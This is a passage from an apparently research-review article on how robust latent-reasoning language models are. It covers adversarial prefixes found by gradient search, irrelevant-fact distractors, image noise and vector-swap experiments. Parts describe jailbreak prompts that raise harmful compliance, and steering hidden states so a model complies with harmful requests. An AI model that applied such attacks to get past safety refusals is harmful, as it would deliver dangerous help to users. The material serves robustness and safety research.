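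These are refusals of plain requests, so they don't show whether more loops make a model harder to mislead. Azizi and colleagues tested that separately by wrapping the requests in standard prompts designed to defeat refusals. For Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the strongest of these prompts raised the share of requests that received harmful help from 8.0% to 71.7% with four loops, and from 44.7% to 83.0% with one. They conclude that the effects of the prompt and the missing loops add together. However, the prompt reduced the share of requests that did not receive harmful help by the same proportion in both cases, from 92.0% to 28.3% with four loops and from 55.3% to 17.0% with one, leaving 31% of the original share.

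The training also caused much of the harm from cutting loops. When Azizi and colleagues gave Huginn ordinary safety training, which checks only the output of the last loop, the model gave harmful help on 19.4% of requests when stopped after four of its 32 loops. When they instead chose the number of loops at random for each training example, the figure was at most 4.0% at every depth. The same method reduced Ouro-1.4B's harmful help at one loop from 27.0% to 0.8%, but the model then refused 58.5% of harmless requests, and its GSM8K accuracy at one loop fell from 43.3% to 30.0%.

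Tests that cut loops from a model trained to use them all, or stop a written chain after 100 tokens, may therefore exaggerate the harm of having few steps. CODI is trained with six vectors from the start, so in this respect it is more like a model trained to use few steps than one trained to use many and then cut short.

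## Tests with misleading text and altered images

In September 2026, Chen and colleagues published the most direct test of whether latent-reasoning models are easy to mislead. They altered the questions given to five text models and the images given to three vision models, and compared the results with those of models that reason in words. The latent models did much worse when an adversary could search for the most damaging change. The difference was smaller when the questions contained ordinary irrelevant sentences, and the latent models did slightly better when the images contained random noise.

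### How the text tests worked

The five latent text models were CODI, SIM-CoT, PCCoT, CoLaR and Render-of-Thought (RoT). The written-chain models were Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The test questions were 300 problems from GSM8K, 100 from SVAMP and 100 from MultiArith.

In the white-box test, Chen and colleagues looked for a separate prefix of three or five tokens for each question. The tokens didn't have to form words or sentences. If $x$ is the question and $z$ the prefix, the search tries to find

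$$\max_{z}\; \big[\, p(\text{chosen wrong answer} \mid z, x) - p(\text{right answer} \mid z, x) \,\big]$$

The search uses gradients, which measure how a slight change to each input would alter this difference, to find tokens worth trying. It favours those that push the model furthest towards the wrong answer. The result is meant to show the worst case rather than normal use.

A prefix could change the correct answer, which would make the test unfair. Chen and colleagues used another language model to check the prefixes found for the latent models. For each model and test set, it flagged at most two of the three-token prefixes and none of the five-token ones.

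The black-box test put one of 30 fixed sentences, such as "The human body has 206 bones" or "Bitcoin was created in 2009", in front of each question, and used no search. For each sentence, Chen and colleagues measured the share of questions a model still got right, out of those it had answered correctly without the sentence, and then averaged this share over all 30.

Such sentences also mislead models that write out their reasoning. *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026) cites work from 2023 which found that they substantially hurt performance on school arithmetic, and lists several benchmarks built since then to measure this effect, including GSM-DC and GSM-Plus. The question is therefore whether latent reasoning makes this weakness worse.

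### Optimised prefixes and ordinary facts

The table shows each model's accuracy on GSM8K in per cent, then the percentage of clean accuracy it retained on GSM8K, SVAMP and MultiArith. The backbones are those that Chen and colleagues list.

| Model | Backbone | GSM8K, clean | GSM8K, five-token prefix | Retained with five-token prefix | Retained with a fixed fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (written chain) | Llama-3.2-1B | 40.67 | 25.33 | 62 / 64 / 70 | 73 / 78 / 82 |
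| DeepSeek (written chain) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 77.33 | 61.44 | 79 / 81 / 97 | 86 / 88 / 97 |
| CODI | Llama-3.2-1B | 56.00 | 3.89 | 7 / 3 / 7 | 64 / 62 / 73 |
| CoLaR | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 27.33 | 0.22 | 1 / 0 / 1 | 32 / 47 / 59 |
| SIM-CoT | GPT-2 | 42.67 | 0.89 | 2 / 5 / 1 | 40 / 28 / 44 |
| PCCoT | GPT-2 | 48.33 | 1.11 | 2 / 1 / 4 | 44 / 41 / 51 |
| RoT | Qwen3-VL-2B | 24.33 | 4.22 | 17 / 23 / 6 | 47 / 72 / 55 |

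Optimised prefixes removed almost all of the latent models' accuracy, while the written-chain models kept most of theirs. With the fixed facts, every latent model still retained less than either written-chain model, but the gap was much narrower for CODI. On GSM8K, CODI retained 55 percentage points less than Llama with optimised prefixes and 9 points less with the facts. The gap shrank from 60 points to 16 on SVAMP and from 63 to 8 on MultiArith. These results suggest that a stray fact in a question harms CODI only somewhat more than its backbone.

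Even the remaining difference is uncertain. The GSM8K figures cover only the 168 problems that CODI had solved and the 122 that Llama had solved, so the standard error of the 9-point gap could be as large as 5.5 points. The gap has the same sign on all three test sets, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the two models were scored on different problems. CODI had solved more, presumably including some harder ones that it could more easily get wrong when distracted, which would make it look less robust than it is.

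The gap between CoLaR and DeepSeek also narrowed on all three test sets but stayed wide. With the added facts, CoLaR retained 0.32 of its clean accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 0.86 for DeepSeek. The facts may not explain all of this loss, because CoLaR draws its latent vectors at random. If it solves a problem on half of its attempts, then after one success it has only an even chance of solving the same unchanged problem again. Chen and colleagues don't report a control in which each model answered the same questions twice.

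They also used a stricter measure, which counts a problem as solved only if the model answers correctly after every one of the 30 facts. The written-chain models again did much better. This measure magnifies small differences. If each fact independently had a 99% chance of leaving an answer unchanged, the answer would have a 74% chance of remaining unchanged across all 30. At 97% per fact, that chance would be 40%.

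The facts are a fairly mild test because they are all about the world in general, and none mentions the people or objects in the problem. In the pen problem, a sentence such as "A seventh box holds eight pencils" would be harder to ignore than the number of bones in the body. A few of the facts could even help, since some school problems require knowing that an hour has 60 minutes.

### Why numbers do so much damage

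Much of the harm that the optimised prefixes did to CODI came from numbers. On GSM8K, 70% of the five-token prefixes optimised against CODI contained a number, compared with less than 1% of those for Llama. On SVAMP, the share for the latent models ranged from 40% for CoLaR to 92% for RoT. Ordinary facts with numbers also hurt the latent models more than random tokens did, while both hurt the written-chain models about equally.

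Chen and colleagues tested the effect of numbers directly by repeating the search with numerical tokens excluded. CODI's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 56.00% to 26.00%, compared with a fall to 7.78% when the search could use any token. Excluding numbers therefore reduced the drop from about 48 points to 30.

The restricted search probably used three-token prefixes, since the 7.78% matches CODI's accuracy with prefixes of that length in the main experiment. Five-token prefixes reduced it to 3.89%. Llama retained 74% of its accuracy with three-token prefixes, very few of which contained numbers. CODI retained 14% with unrestricted prefixes and 46% when the prefixes contained no numbers. On this comparison, sensitivity to numbers explains slightly more than half of the gap between the two models.

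CODI's sensitivity may come from its narrow training, which could have taught the model to use every number in a question. A model trained to write out the same bare equations could pick up the same habit, so the cause could be the training problems, compression or both.

One example shows irrelevant numbers affecting CODI's latent vectors. The problem involves a 50-cent fine on each of eight library books, or four dollars in total. With no prefix or a prefix without numbers, the token that best matched the first latent vector was "4". With a numerical prefix, the best match was "467", followed by "466" and "477".

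Chen and colleagues also measured how far each attack turned the vectors from their usual direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. For CODI on GSM8K, the similarity between the vectors for original and altered questions was 0.76 with optimised prefixes and 0.63 with ordinary facts. The facts turned the vectors further but reduced accuracy much less. RoT's vectors barely moved in either test, with similarities of 0.94 and 0.93, yet it lost more than half of its accuracy in both. The change in direction is therefore a poor predictor of lost accuracy. The optimised prefixes may push the vectors in a particularly harmful direction, or may affect the answer directly, since the model can still read the prefix when it answers.

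Chen and colleagues describe the text models' latent dynamics as brittle. That fits poorly with the stable motion that Duraipandian and colleagues found in CODI. They found even more stable motion in its SIM-CoT version, yet SIM-CoT was less robust than CODI in nearly all of these tests. The two studies used different backbones for CODI, so they don't directly contradict each other, but a chain of vectors that settles down on ordinary questions can evidently still be led to a wrong answer.

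### Whether the search works equally well on written chains

Gradient-based searches suit latent models unusually well. Every operation between the prefix and the answer is continuous, so the adversary can calculate how a change to the prefix would alter the first vector, how that would alter the second, and so on. If $e$ is the prefix's embedding and $\mathcal{L}$ is the quantity that the adversary wants to increase, one part of the gradient is

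$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_N}\, \frac{\partial h_N}{\partial h_{N-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_2}{\partial h_1}\, \frac{\partial h_1}{\partial e}$$

The other parts follow routes that bypass some or all of the vectors. In a written chain, the route through the reasoning includes choosing a token at every step. A small enough change leaves each choice as it was, so this rounding removes small errors from the chain. It also makes the derivative of the choice zero almost everywhere, so an adversary can't use the gradient to find a prefix that would change the reasoning.

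An adversary can work around this by generating the whole chain for each candidate prefix and checking the answer, but this takes a lot of compute when the chain is long. A latent model needs only a few passes per prefix, so compression also reduces the compute needed for an attack.

Chen and colleagues set out the gradient calculation for the latent models but don't explain how they adapted it to the two written-chain text models. Their results suggest that the search worked poorly on at least one of these, DeepSeek. A prefix optimised for a single question should do far more harm than an average irrelevant fact. On MultiArith, the optimised prefixes reduced CODI's retained accuracy to 7%, compared with 73% for the facts, but DeepSeek retained 97% in both tests. On GSM8K, DeepSeek retained 79% with the optimised prefixes and 86% with the facts. Longer prefixes should also do at least as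 much harm as shorter ones, because they give an adversary more options, but DeepSeek scored slightly higher on GSM8K with five-token prefixes (61.44%) than with three-token ones (60.67%).

DeepSeek may be so robust that no short prefix would mislead it on most of these problems, but the results would look much the same if damaging prefixes existed and the search couldn't find them. The evidence for Llama is more mixed. Five-token prefixes did more harm than three-token ones on every test set, but an optimised prefix still left Llama with 62% of its GSM8K accuracy, not far below the 73% it kept after an average fact.

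Gradients can make image attacks much more effective. Chen and colleagues first attacked LVR, one of the vision models, using only the probabilities it gave to each answer. After 300 queries per question, its accuracy on MMVP, a set of questions about easily confused images, fell from 70.66% to 49.33%. With gradients, it fell to 3.33%. If gradients helped much less on written chains, the large white-box gap would partly reflect how easy it is to search for a successful attack on each model.

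Difficulty of attack is still useful in practice, since a real adversary would face the same obstacle. But damaging inputs may still exist, and better methods may find them. Trying CODI's prefixes on Llama and Llama's on CODI could help show whether such inputs are absent or only hard to find, but Chen and colleagues tested this kind of transfer only between vision models. The fixed facts avoid this problem because nobody used gradients to choose them, so they are better evidence about compression than the much larger white-box differences.

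### What the written-chain models control for

Even with the fixed facts, the comparison doesn't control for the latent models' extra training on specific kinds of problem, which can change a model substantially. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B to write out solutions to the same problems they used to train CODI. The table compares the percentage accuracy they measured with the accuracy Chen and colleagues found for plain Llama and for CODI.

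| Test set | Plain Llama, written chain | Fine-tuned Llama, written chain | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 40.67 | 61.6 | 56.00 |
| SVAMP | 58.00 | 66.7 | 61.00 |
| MultiArith | 61.00 | 99.3 | 98.00 |

On GSM8K and MultiArith, CODI's accuracy is much closer to the fine-tuned written-chain model's than to plain Llama's, but on SVAMP it is slightly closer to plain Llama's. Chen and colleagues nevertheless compared CODI with plain Llama and did not test the fine-tuned model.

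Testing that model with the 30 facts would require no search and would answer much of the question. If it retained about 64% of its accuracy on GSM8K, as CODI did, the narrow training would be enough to explain the gap. If it retained 73% or more, the case against latent reasoning would be much stronger. It could also retain less than CODI, since it too learned only from bare equations.

The right comparison for CoLaR is unclear. Chen and colleagues list its backbone as DeepSeek, but Tan and colleagues, who developed CoLaR, used DeepSeek only for MATH, a set of harder problems. They built their main school-arithmetic model on Llama-3.2-1B, and it scored 26.8% on GSM8K, 48.4% on SVAMP and 86.4% on MultiArith. The CoLaR model in the robustness tests had similar scores of 27.33%, 47.00% and 88.00%, so it could be the same one. Chen and colleagues also write that several of the latent models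 are built on Llama, although they list Llama as the backbone only for CODI.

If CoLaR does run on Llama, its retained accuracy of 0.32 on GSM8K should be compared with Llama's 0.73 instead of DeepSeek's 0.86. The gap would shrink from 54 points to 40, which is still large. A matched control would be a better comparison here too. Tan and colleagues trained one, a Llama that writes out its reasoning, and it scored 49.4% on GSM8K.

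The other three latent text models have no baseline. SIM-CoT and PCCoT run on GPT-2, which has about a tenth as many parameters as Llama-3.2-1B, and the tests included no written-chain GPT-2. With the fixed facts on GSM8K, these two models retained 20 to 23 points less than CODI, while CODI and Llama differed by only 9 points. Backbone size may be one reason, though RoT also retained less than CODI on that set and has the largest backbone of the text models. A written-chain GPT-2 from Shen and colleagues, which scores 44.1% on GSM8K, would be a natural control for SIM-CoT and PCCoT.

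Chen and colleagues present their findings as evidence of risk, not a complete account of latent reasoning, and acknowledge that they tested only a few designs and a few kinds of alteration. As of early October 2026, no one seems to have independently replicated the findings. In the closest earlier study, Zhang and colleagues interfered with Coconut's vectors and its training data but did not search for misleading prefixes.

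### Noise in images

The image tests come closer to controlling for the backbone, because all three latent models started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was also the written-chain baseline. In *Latent Visual Reasoning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained the first model, LVR, to produce vectors that reconstruct the part of an image relevant to the question. The other two, Monet and SkiLa, use similar methods. But as with the text models, the latent models had extra training that the baseline lacked.

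The adversary could change each pixel brightness value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, which a person would hardly notice. In the white-box test, the adversary used gradients to choose the changes. In the random test, every value went up or down by 4 with equal probability, and Chen and colleagues tested the models on 50 such patterns. They used 100 to 150 questions from each of V* (small details in large images), MMVP, and MMStar (general visual reasoning).

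The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after adding optimised noise, and the share of correct answers that stayed correct under random noise, averaged over noise patterns.

| Model | V*, optimised | V*, random | MMVP, optimised | MMVP, random | MMStar, optimised | MMStar, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (written chain) | 42.00 → 8.67 | 91.9 | 72.67 → 10.89 | 91.8 | 56.00 → 18.33 | 88.1 |
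| LVR | 72.00 → 0.33 | 97.2 | 70.67 → 3.33 | 94.2 | 62.00 → 11.33 | 92.7 |
| Monet | 70.00 → 3.33 | 98.1 | 68.67 → 3.78 | 95.5 | 59.00 → 8.67 | 97.1 |
| SkiLa | 73.00 → 6.33 | 94.8 | 68.67 → 1.78 | 95.5 | 55.00 → 5.00 | 88.3 |

Optimised noise left every latent model with lower accuracy than Qwen, the written-chain model, but it severely reduced Qwen's accuracy too. With random noise, all three latent models retained more accuracy than Qwen on all three test sets, although SkiLa's lead on MMStar was negligible.

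The V* result is the least reliable, though it looks the most dramatic, because Qwen's clean score of 42.00% is suspiciously low. Park, Jung and Kang (2026), in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, measured 79.6% for the same model on the full benchmark. Chen and colleagues halved the height and width of the V* images to save memory, but the latent models were given the same smaller images and their scores fell far less. LVR scored 81.2% in the tests by Park and colleagues and 72.00% here, a gap of 9 points, compared with 38 for Qwen. The rest of Qwen's gap may be due to how it was prompted or how its answers were extracted from its written reasoning.

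A score of 42% on V* is also not far above what a model can get while barely using the image. LVR, Monet and SkiLa still scored between 35.6% and 38.7% when Park and colleagues retrained them with nearly every path from image to answer blocked. Many of Qwen's correct answers in the robustness test may therefore have been lucky guesses, which are poor evidence of how noise affects reasoning. MMVP is a sounder comparison because Qwen's 72.67% is close to the 70.3% that Park and colleagues measured. On MMVP, Qwen kept 15% of its accuracy under optimised noise and the latent models kept 3% to 6%, a clear difference but a much smaller one than the V* figures suggest.

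Qwen's advantage may also reflect where the attack was aimed. Chen and colleagues optimised the noise to make a wrong answer more likely at the end of the question, immediately before the model began to reason. Their swap experiments suggest that the vectors of these vision models have little influence on the answer, so an initial preference for the wrong answer would usually survive. Qwen could still reconsider while writing out its reasoning. Chen and colleagues suggest that this opportunity explains its advantage, in line with the argument that further steps allow correction. But they didn't optimise the noise against the answer that Qwen gives after reasoning, which might have done more damage. The attack may therefore have been better suited to models without a written chain, and the test can't show how much the chain itself protected Qwen.

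Noise transferred unevenly between models, which makes a simple ranking even harder. Chen and colleagues took questions that all three latent models had answered correctly and applied the noise optimised for one model to the others. Noise made for SkiLa reduced Monet's accuracy to 0% on V* but only to 97% on MMVP. The average V* image has about 17 times as many pixels as an MMVP image, so the adversary can alter many more values, which may explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues did not apply any of this noise to Qwen, so the results don't show whether a written chain would have resisted noise designed for another model.

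Latent models may have done better under random noise because they settle on an answer before reasoning, which leaves fewer later steps at which noise can change it. Qwen's written chain may also vary from run to run if its words are sampled, in which case it would lose some answers even without noise. Under a stricter measure that requires a correct answer under all 50 patterns, the latent models still retained more in most cases, but SkiLa retained less than Qwen on MMVP (69% compared with 74%).

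Other work also finds that robustness to noisy images doesn't depend simply on having an explicit reasoning chain. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) reports that a robot-control model with latent reasoning withstood noise and blur better than one without reasoning, but the comparison did not include a model with a written chain. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) compared standard vision models with models whose explicit reasoning picks out parts of the image, using eight kinds of image corruption and white-box attacks with the same limits for both. Explicit visual reasoning improved accuracy but made the models more fragile, perhaps because an error in locating the relevant part of an image can cause errors in every later step.

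## Whether the answer depends on the vectors

Extra reasoning steps can correct a mistake only if the answer depends on them. If a latent-reasoning model answers from the question alone, producing vectors gives it no chance to revise its initial answer. Suppose someone adds "the answer is 42" to the pen problem, and this makes 42 the most likely answer before the model has produced any vectors. A model whose answer doesn't depend on its vectors would still answer 42, even if one of them represented 19.

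A model whose answer doesn't depend on its vectors would withstand any amount of noise in them. It should therefore have high internal robustness, but its input robustness should be no better than that of a model that answers immediately. Researchers test for this by removing, replacing or altering the vectors and checking whether the answer changes.

### What the vectors add to the training

Hao and colleagues compared versions of GPT-2 whose results separate the effect of Coconut's vectors from that of its curriculum. Some had pause tokens in place of the vectors, and others had neither. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

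| Training | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Questions and answers only, with pause tokens | 16.4 | 77.7 | 75.9 |
| Curriculum, nothing in place of deleted steps | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Curriculum with pause tokens | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Curriculum with latent vectors (Coconut) | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |

On GSM8K, Coconut scored 17.6 points higher than a model trained only on questions and answers. The curriculum accounts for 5.1 points, the pause tokens for 2.5 and the vectors for 10.0. On ProsQA, the total gain was 20.3 points, of which the curriculum accounts for 18.8. The vectors account for 0.4, which is within the margin of error. Hao and colleagues suggest that arithmetic needs the extra computation, while the logic puzzles don't.

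These results show that GPT-2 can learn the puzzles without vectors. They don't show whether a model trained with vectors uses them, because each row of the table comes from a separately trained model. That requires a test on the trained model itself. Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran one by cutting Coconut off before its first vector, and its answers on ProsQA hardly changed. This suggests that the trained model hardly uses the vectors on these puzzles.

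### Swapping and steering Coconut's vectors

Zhang and colleagues ran their MMLU swaps on four backbones, giving each model the reasoning from another question. They also counted how many answers changed. All figures are percentages.

| Backbone | Written chain: accuracy, own → swapped | Written chain: answers changed | Coconut: accuracy, own → swapped | Coconut: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
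| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 → 43.4 | 52.8 | 60.9 → 61.0 | 17.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 → 25.3 | 73.1 | 39.7 → 40.6 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 → 37.3 | 62.3 | 71.3 → 69.9 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.9 | 74.4 → 71.0 | 23.1 |

With Llama 3 8B, the swap changed 17.9% of Coconut's answers but left accuracy almost the same, so about as many answers must have gone from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The vectors influenced the answers without making them more accurate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the vectors are placeholders rather than reasoning.

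That conclusion is too broad, because Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned these models only on ProntoQA's logic puzzles. The vectors had never been trained to help with MMLU's exam questions, so it isn't surprising that they held nothing useful. Written chains don't have this disadvantage, because the backbones could already write out reasoning on many subjects before the fine-tuning. A written chain may also state its conclusion, and a model given another question's chain can copy the wrong letter. Two of the written-chain models fell to about 25%, which is what copying an unrelated letter would give.

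A fairer test would swap vectors on a task where the model had learned to use them. Zhang and colleagues reproduced the original GPT-2 version of Coconut, which scored 34.2% on GSM8K, but they don't report swapping its vectors.

A second experiment tested whether changing the models' hidden states could make them comply with harmful requests. A simple classifier at each layer learned to tell harmful requests from safe ones by their hidden states. The experiment then shifted those states by the smallest amount that made the classifier label a harmful request as safe. Changing the states of the written chain made Llama 3 8B comply with 50.0% of requests and Llama 2 7B with 57.9%. Changing the latent vectors worked on only 5.0% and 0%. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the two rates were close, at 11.9% for the written chain and 9.6% for the vectors.

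When the goal was instead to give the models a particular personality, the contrast was clear for Qwen too. Steering the written chain raised the share of Qwen's replies that fitted the personality from 8% to 94%, while steering the vectors raised it only from 7.5% to 9.5%.

The steering tests used the same ProntoQA training, so the vectors were no more likely to represent harm or personality than exam subjects. The amount of interference also differed, because Coconut had five vectors to alter, while Zhang and colleagues altered the states of every token in the written chains, which usually have many more tokens.

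### Which attacks work through the reasoning

Chen and colleagues ran swaps on models trained for the task. For each GSM8K problem, they collected the model's reasoning on the original question and on a version with a misleading prefix. They then combined each version of the question with each version of the reasoning and measured the accuracy of the final answer. For written reasoning, they used Qwen3-0.6B, which marks where its reasoning begins and ends, so the text is easy to replace.

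| Model | Clean question, clean reasoning | Clean question, attacked reasoning | Attacked question, clean reasoning | Attacked question, attacked reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B (written chain) | 70.67 | 35.33 | 70.33 | 32.33 |
| CODI | 56.00 | 33.00 | 25.67 | 2.67 |
| SIM-CoT | 42.67 | 10.67 | 23.67 | 0.67 |
| PCCoT | 48.33 | 25.00 | 30.33 | 0.33 |
| CoLaR | 27.33 | 1.00 | 25.33 | 0.00 |
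| Render-of-Thought (RoT) | 24.33 | 23.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The attacks on Qwen3 and CoLaR worked almost entirely through their effect on the reasoning. The prefix in the question did almost no harm when the models received their clean reasoning, and restoring the original question barely helped when they received the attacked reasoning.

The attack on RoT bypassed the vectors. Clean vectors corrected almost none of its wrong answers, and attacked vectors made almost none of its correct answers wrong. This explains how an optimised prefix could eliminate most of RoT's accuracy while barely changing the direction of its vectors.

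The attack lowered CODI's accuracy by 53.3 points, the sum of a 23.0-point drop from the attacked vectors alone and a 30.3-point drop from the attacked question alone. An attack can therefore do serious damage without corrupting CODI's reasoning, because the model reads the prefix again when it answers. SIM-CoT and PCCoT also lost accuracy through both the vectors and the question.

The swaps show how an attack works, but they don't establish whether a model uses its vectors. RoT's clean and attacked vectors are so similar that exchanging them could have little effect, even if the answer depended heavily on them. The vectors of different questions also had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in RoT, compared with 0.28 in CODI, which suggests that RoT's vectors carry little information about the particular question. Setting the vectors to zero would have been a more direct test, but Chen and colleagues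 did this only with image models.

On GSM8K, the models with the least influential vectors were the hardest to mislead, the opposite of what we would expect if idle vectors were the main reason for the text models' fragility. For each model, the table shows the share of clean accuracy it lost when given attacked vectors with a clean question, and the share it kept in the main five-token test.

| Model | Clean accuracy lost to attacked vectors | Clean accuracy retained with a five-token prefix |
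|---|---|---|
| CoLaR | 96% | 0.8% |
| SIM-CoT | 75% | 2.1% |
| PCCoT | 48% | 2.3% |
| CODI | 41% | 6.9% |
| RoT | 3% | 17.3% |

This is weak evidence that relying on the vectors causes fragility, because there are only five models, they differ in many other ways, and a more effective attack would raise the first number and lower the second. On MultiArith, CODI also retained slightly more than RoT. But the figures are evidence against unused vectors as a general explanation for fragility, since CoLaR depends heavily on its vectors and was still the easiest model to mislead.

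A model that depends on its reasoning is protected only if the reasoning corrects the mistake. Qwen3 followed its chain so closely that an attacked chain halved its accuracy even when it was given the original question. Any protection must therefore have come while it was writing the chain, and it was incomplete, since Qwen3 kept only 46% of its accuracy under attack. Llama and DeepSeek kept more of theirs in the main test, but Qwen3-0.6B is smaller than either. It is also not the backbone of any latent model in the table, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from writing the reasoning out.

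### Image models with their vectors set to zero

The idle-vector explanation fits the image models better. Chen and colleagues replaced every latent vector with zeros and retested the models on unaltered images. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after the replacement.

| Model | V* | MMVP | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LVR | 72.00 → 72.00 | 70.67 → 68.67 | 62.00 → 58.00 |
| Monet | 70.00 → 62.00 | 68.67 → 60.66 | 59.00 → 57.00 |
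| SkiLa | 73.00 → 73.00 | 68.67 → 68.00 | 55.00 → 51.00 |

LVR and SkiLa lost at most 4 points, and nothing on V*. Monet lost 8 points on two of the three sets, so its vectors had some effect. They may have held useful information about the image, or Monet may have needed inputs that resembled its usual vectors, whatever their content, and zeros were too different. Giving Monet the vectors from a different image would help to separate these explanations, but Chen and colleagues exchanged vectors only between the clean and attacked versions of the same image, and those vectors were almost identical, with a similarity of about 0.99.

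Restoring the clean vectors raised accuracy on attacked images by less than 5 points across the three models and three test sets. Giving Qwen2.5-VL, the written-chain model, its clean chain raised accuracy much more, from 8% to 25% on V*, from 9% to 40% on MMVP and from 18% to 52% on MMStar. Part of this gain may have come from copying an answer stated in the chain, but it shows that text can override a misleading image in a way that these latent vectors can't.

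These results fit Chen and colleagues' suggestion that a written chain protects a model by letting it revise its first preference. The latent models would then be fragile because they lack a working chain, not because their vectors are continuous. If so, Qwen2.5-VL should be about as fragile as they are when it answers immediately. Chen and colleagues did not test this, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

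### Shortcuts in the training data

Zhang and colleagues propose that Coconut relies on shortcuts rather than its latent vectors to produce answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with Coconut on data that contained misleading patterns, then tested it on data without them.

In the first experiment, they rearranged the answer options in MMLU's training questions so that option C was correct about 75% of the time. In the test questions, all four options were correct equally often. Accuracy fell only slightly, but about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% after training on the original data. The model seems to have defaulted to C mainly on questions it couldn't otherwise answer.

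The second experiment used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write a passage full of information about the correct answer without saying that it was the answer. As an illustration, they describe adding "Trump recently visited China" before a question about who is president of the United States. After training with such passages, Coconut's accuracy depended almost entirely on them:

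- With a passage about the correct answer, accuracy was close to 100%.
- Without a passage, it was 13%.
- With a passage about a wrong answer, it was close to 0%.

A Coconut model trained without the passages scored slightly above 60% in all three tests. Coconut training alone therefore doesn't make a model follow such cues. The model trained with the passages learned to follow them when they reliably pointed to the right answer in training, as any model might.

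Zhang and colleagues argue that the latent vectors made the problem worse. Their models learned from full written chains in the first epoch and from a mixture of vectors and text after that. When the passage pointed to a wrong answer, that answer accounted for 20% of the model's errors after the first epoch and nearly 100% from the second epoch onward. The timing fits their argument, but the second epoch also gave the model another pass over the biased data. A written-chain model might have shown the same jump, but Zhang and colleagues didn't train one for as long.

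The training schedule also gives reason to doubt that the vectors encourage shortcuts. The model began to follow the passage almost every time in the second epoch, when a single vector replaced only the first step of each solution. Solutions had up to six steps, so most of the reasoning in the longer ones was still text. A written-chain model trained on the same biased data for six epochs would show whether vectors encourage shortcuts. Without that comparison, the experiments show only that Coconut doesn't prevent them.

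### When the vectors matter

Latent vectors affect the answer most on arithmetic problems, in models that learned to use them for arithmetic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured this by ending the latent reasoning early. In one of their examples, a man fetches five pails of water in the morning and six in the afternoon, each holding five litres, and the model has to find the total. It answered 85 litres with zero or one vector, 55 (the correct answer) with two, 165 with three, and 55 with four or more.

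They recorded when the final answer first appeared (after two vectors in this example) and when it stopped changing (after four). On GSM8K, Coconut and CODI generally needed between half and two-thirds of their vectors to reach their final answer, while the written-chain model needed nearly all of its steps. On ProsQA, the latent models needed almost none of their vectors, but the written-chain model still needed 92% of its steps, so the puzzles don't make reasoning unnecessary for every model.

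The arithmetic vectors also contain recognisable calculations. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the ten highest-scoring tokens at each latent step for all the intermediate results of a known solution, in an order that would let the model compute the answer. They treated numbers from the question as already available. They found a complete solution for 93% of Coconut's correct answers and 71% of CODI's, but for only 36% and 24% of their wrong ones. When they searched instead for five solutions taken from other problems, they found at least one in only 7% of the problems Coconut answered correctly and 2% of those CODI did.

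The search succeeded less often on longer problems. For Coconut, it found a solution for 99% of correctly answered problems with two steps and 38% of those with five, although the five-step group had only 13 problems. Vectors may hold longer calculations less reliably, or store them in a form that the search misses. In either case, only the early-stopping results show that the model uses the numbers in its vectors.

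Li and colleagues set one vector at a time to zero. This changed more answers on arithmetic than on everyday knowledge, and some vectors, often those in the middle of the chain, mattered much more than others. They also stopped the reasoning after each vector and recorded when the model first gave the correct answer. On CommonsenseQA, models solved most of the problems they could solve within the first few vectors, but on GSM8K the number solved often kept rising up to the sixth.

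This count cannot fall, because a problem stays counted as solved even if the model later changes its answer. In the example with the pails, the problem would count as solved after two vectors, although the model gave the wrong answer after three. Some of the increase on GSM8K may therefore reflect unstable answers rather than useful computation.

Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, asked a stricter question, namely whether the vectors can stand in for the written reasoning. They compared a model's predictions for the last part of an answer after it received the written reasoning, the latent vectors or nothing in between. If $D(\mathbf{T})$ is the average difference between the predictions with the vectors $\mathbf{T}$ and those with the written reasoning, and $D(\varnothing)$ is the difference when the model receives neither, the share of the reasoning that the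 vectors recover is

$$R(\mathbf{T}) = 1 - \frac{D(\mathbf{T})}{D(\varnothing)}$$

The score is 1 if the vectors have the same effect as the text and 0 if they are no better than leaving them out. Seddik and Fard measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing probability distributions. As controls, they use random vectors and the vectors from another question.

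On GSM8K, CODI and SIM-CoT recovered most of the written reasoning and outperformed both controls. Methods that fed vectors back into a model without training recovered little, and substituting another question's vectors worked about as well. This supports a narrower reading of the MMLU swaps, in which vectors are interchangeable when the model hasn't learned to use them for the task.

CoLaR failed the test, although Chen and colleagues found that attacking its vectors destroyed nearly all of its accuracy. Both results are possible because a vector can control the answer, so that corrupting it ruins a correct one, and still lack the information that written reasoning would have contained. Tests of whether vectors affect the answer therefore need to be distinguished from tests of what they contain.

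### Why noise harms some models and not others

These differences explain why two studies of Coconut seem to contradict each other. Zou and colleagues tested a GPT-2 model whose vectors had been trained to carry arithmetic results, and found that even low levels of Gaussian noise in the vectors reduced accuracy on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues tested larger models on subjects their vectors had not been trained for, and found that interfering with the vectors had almost no effect.

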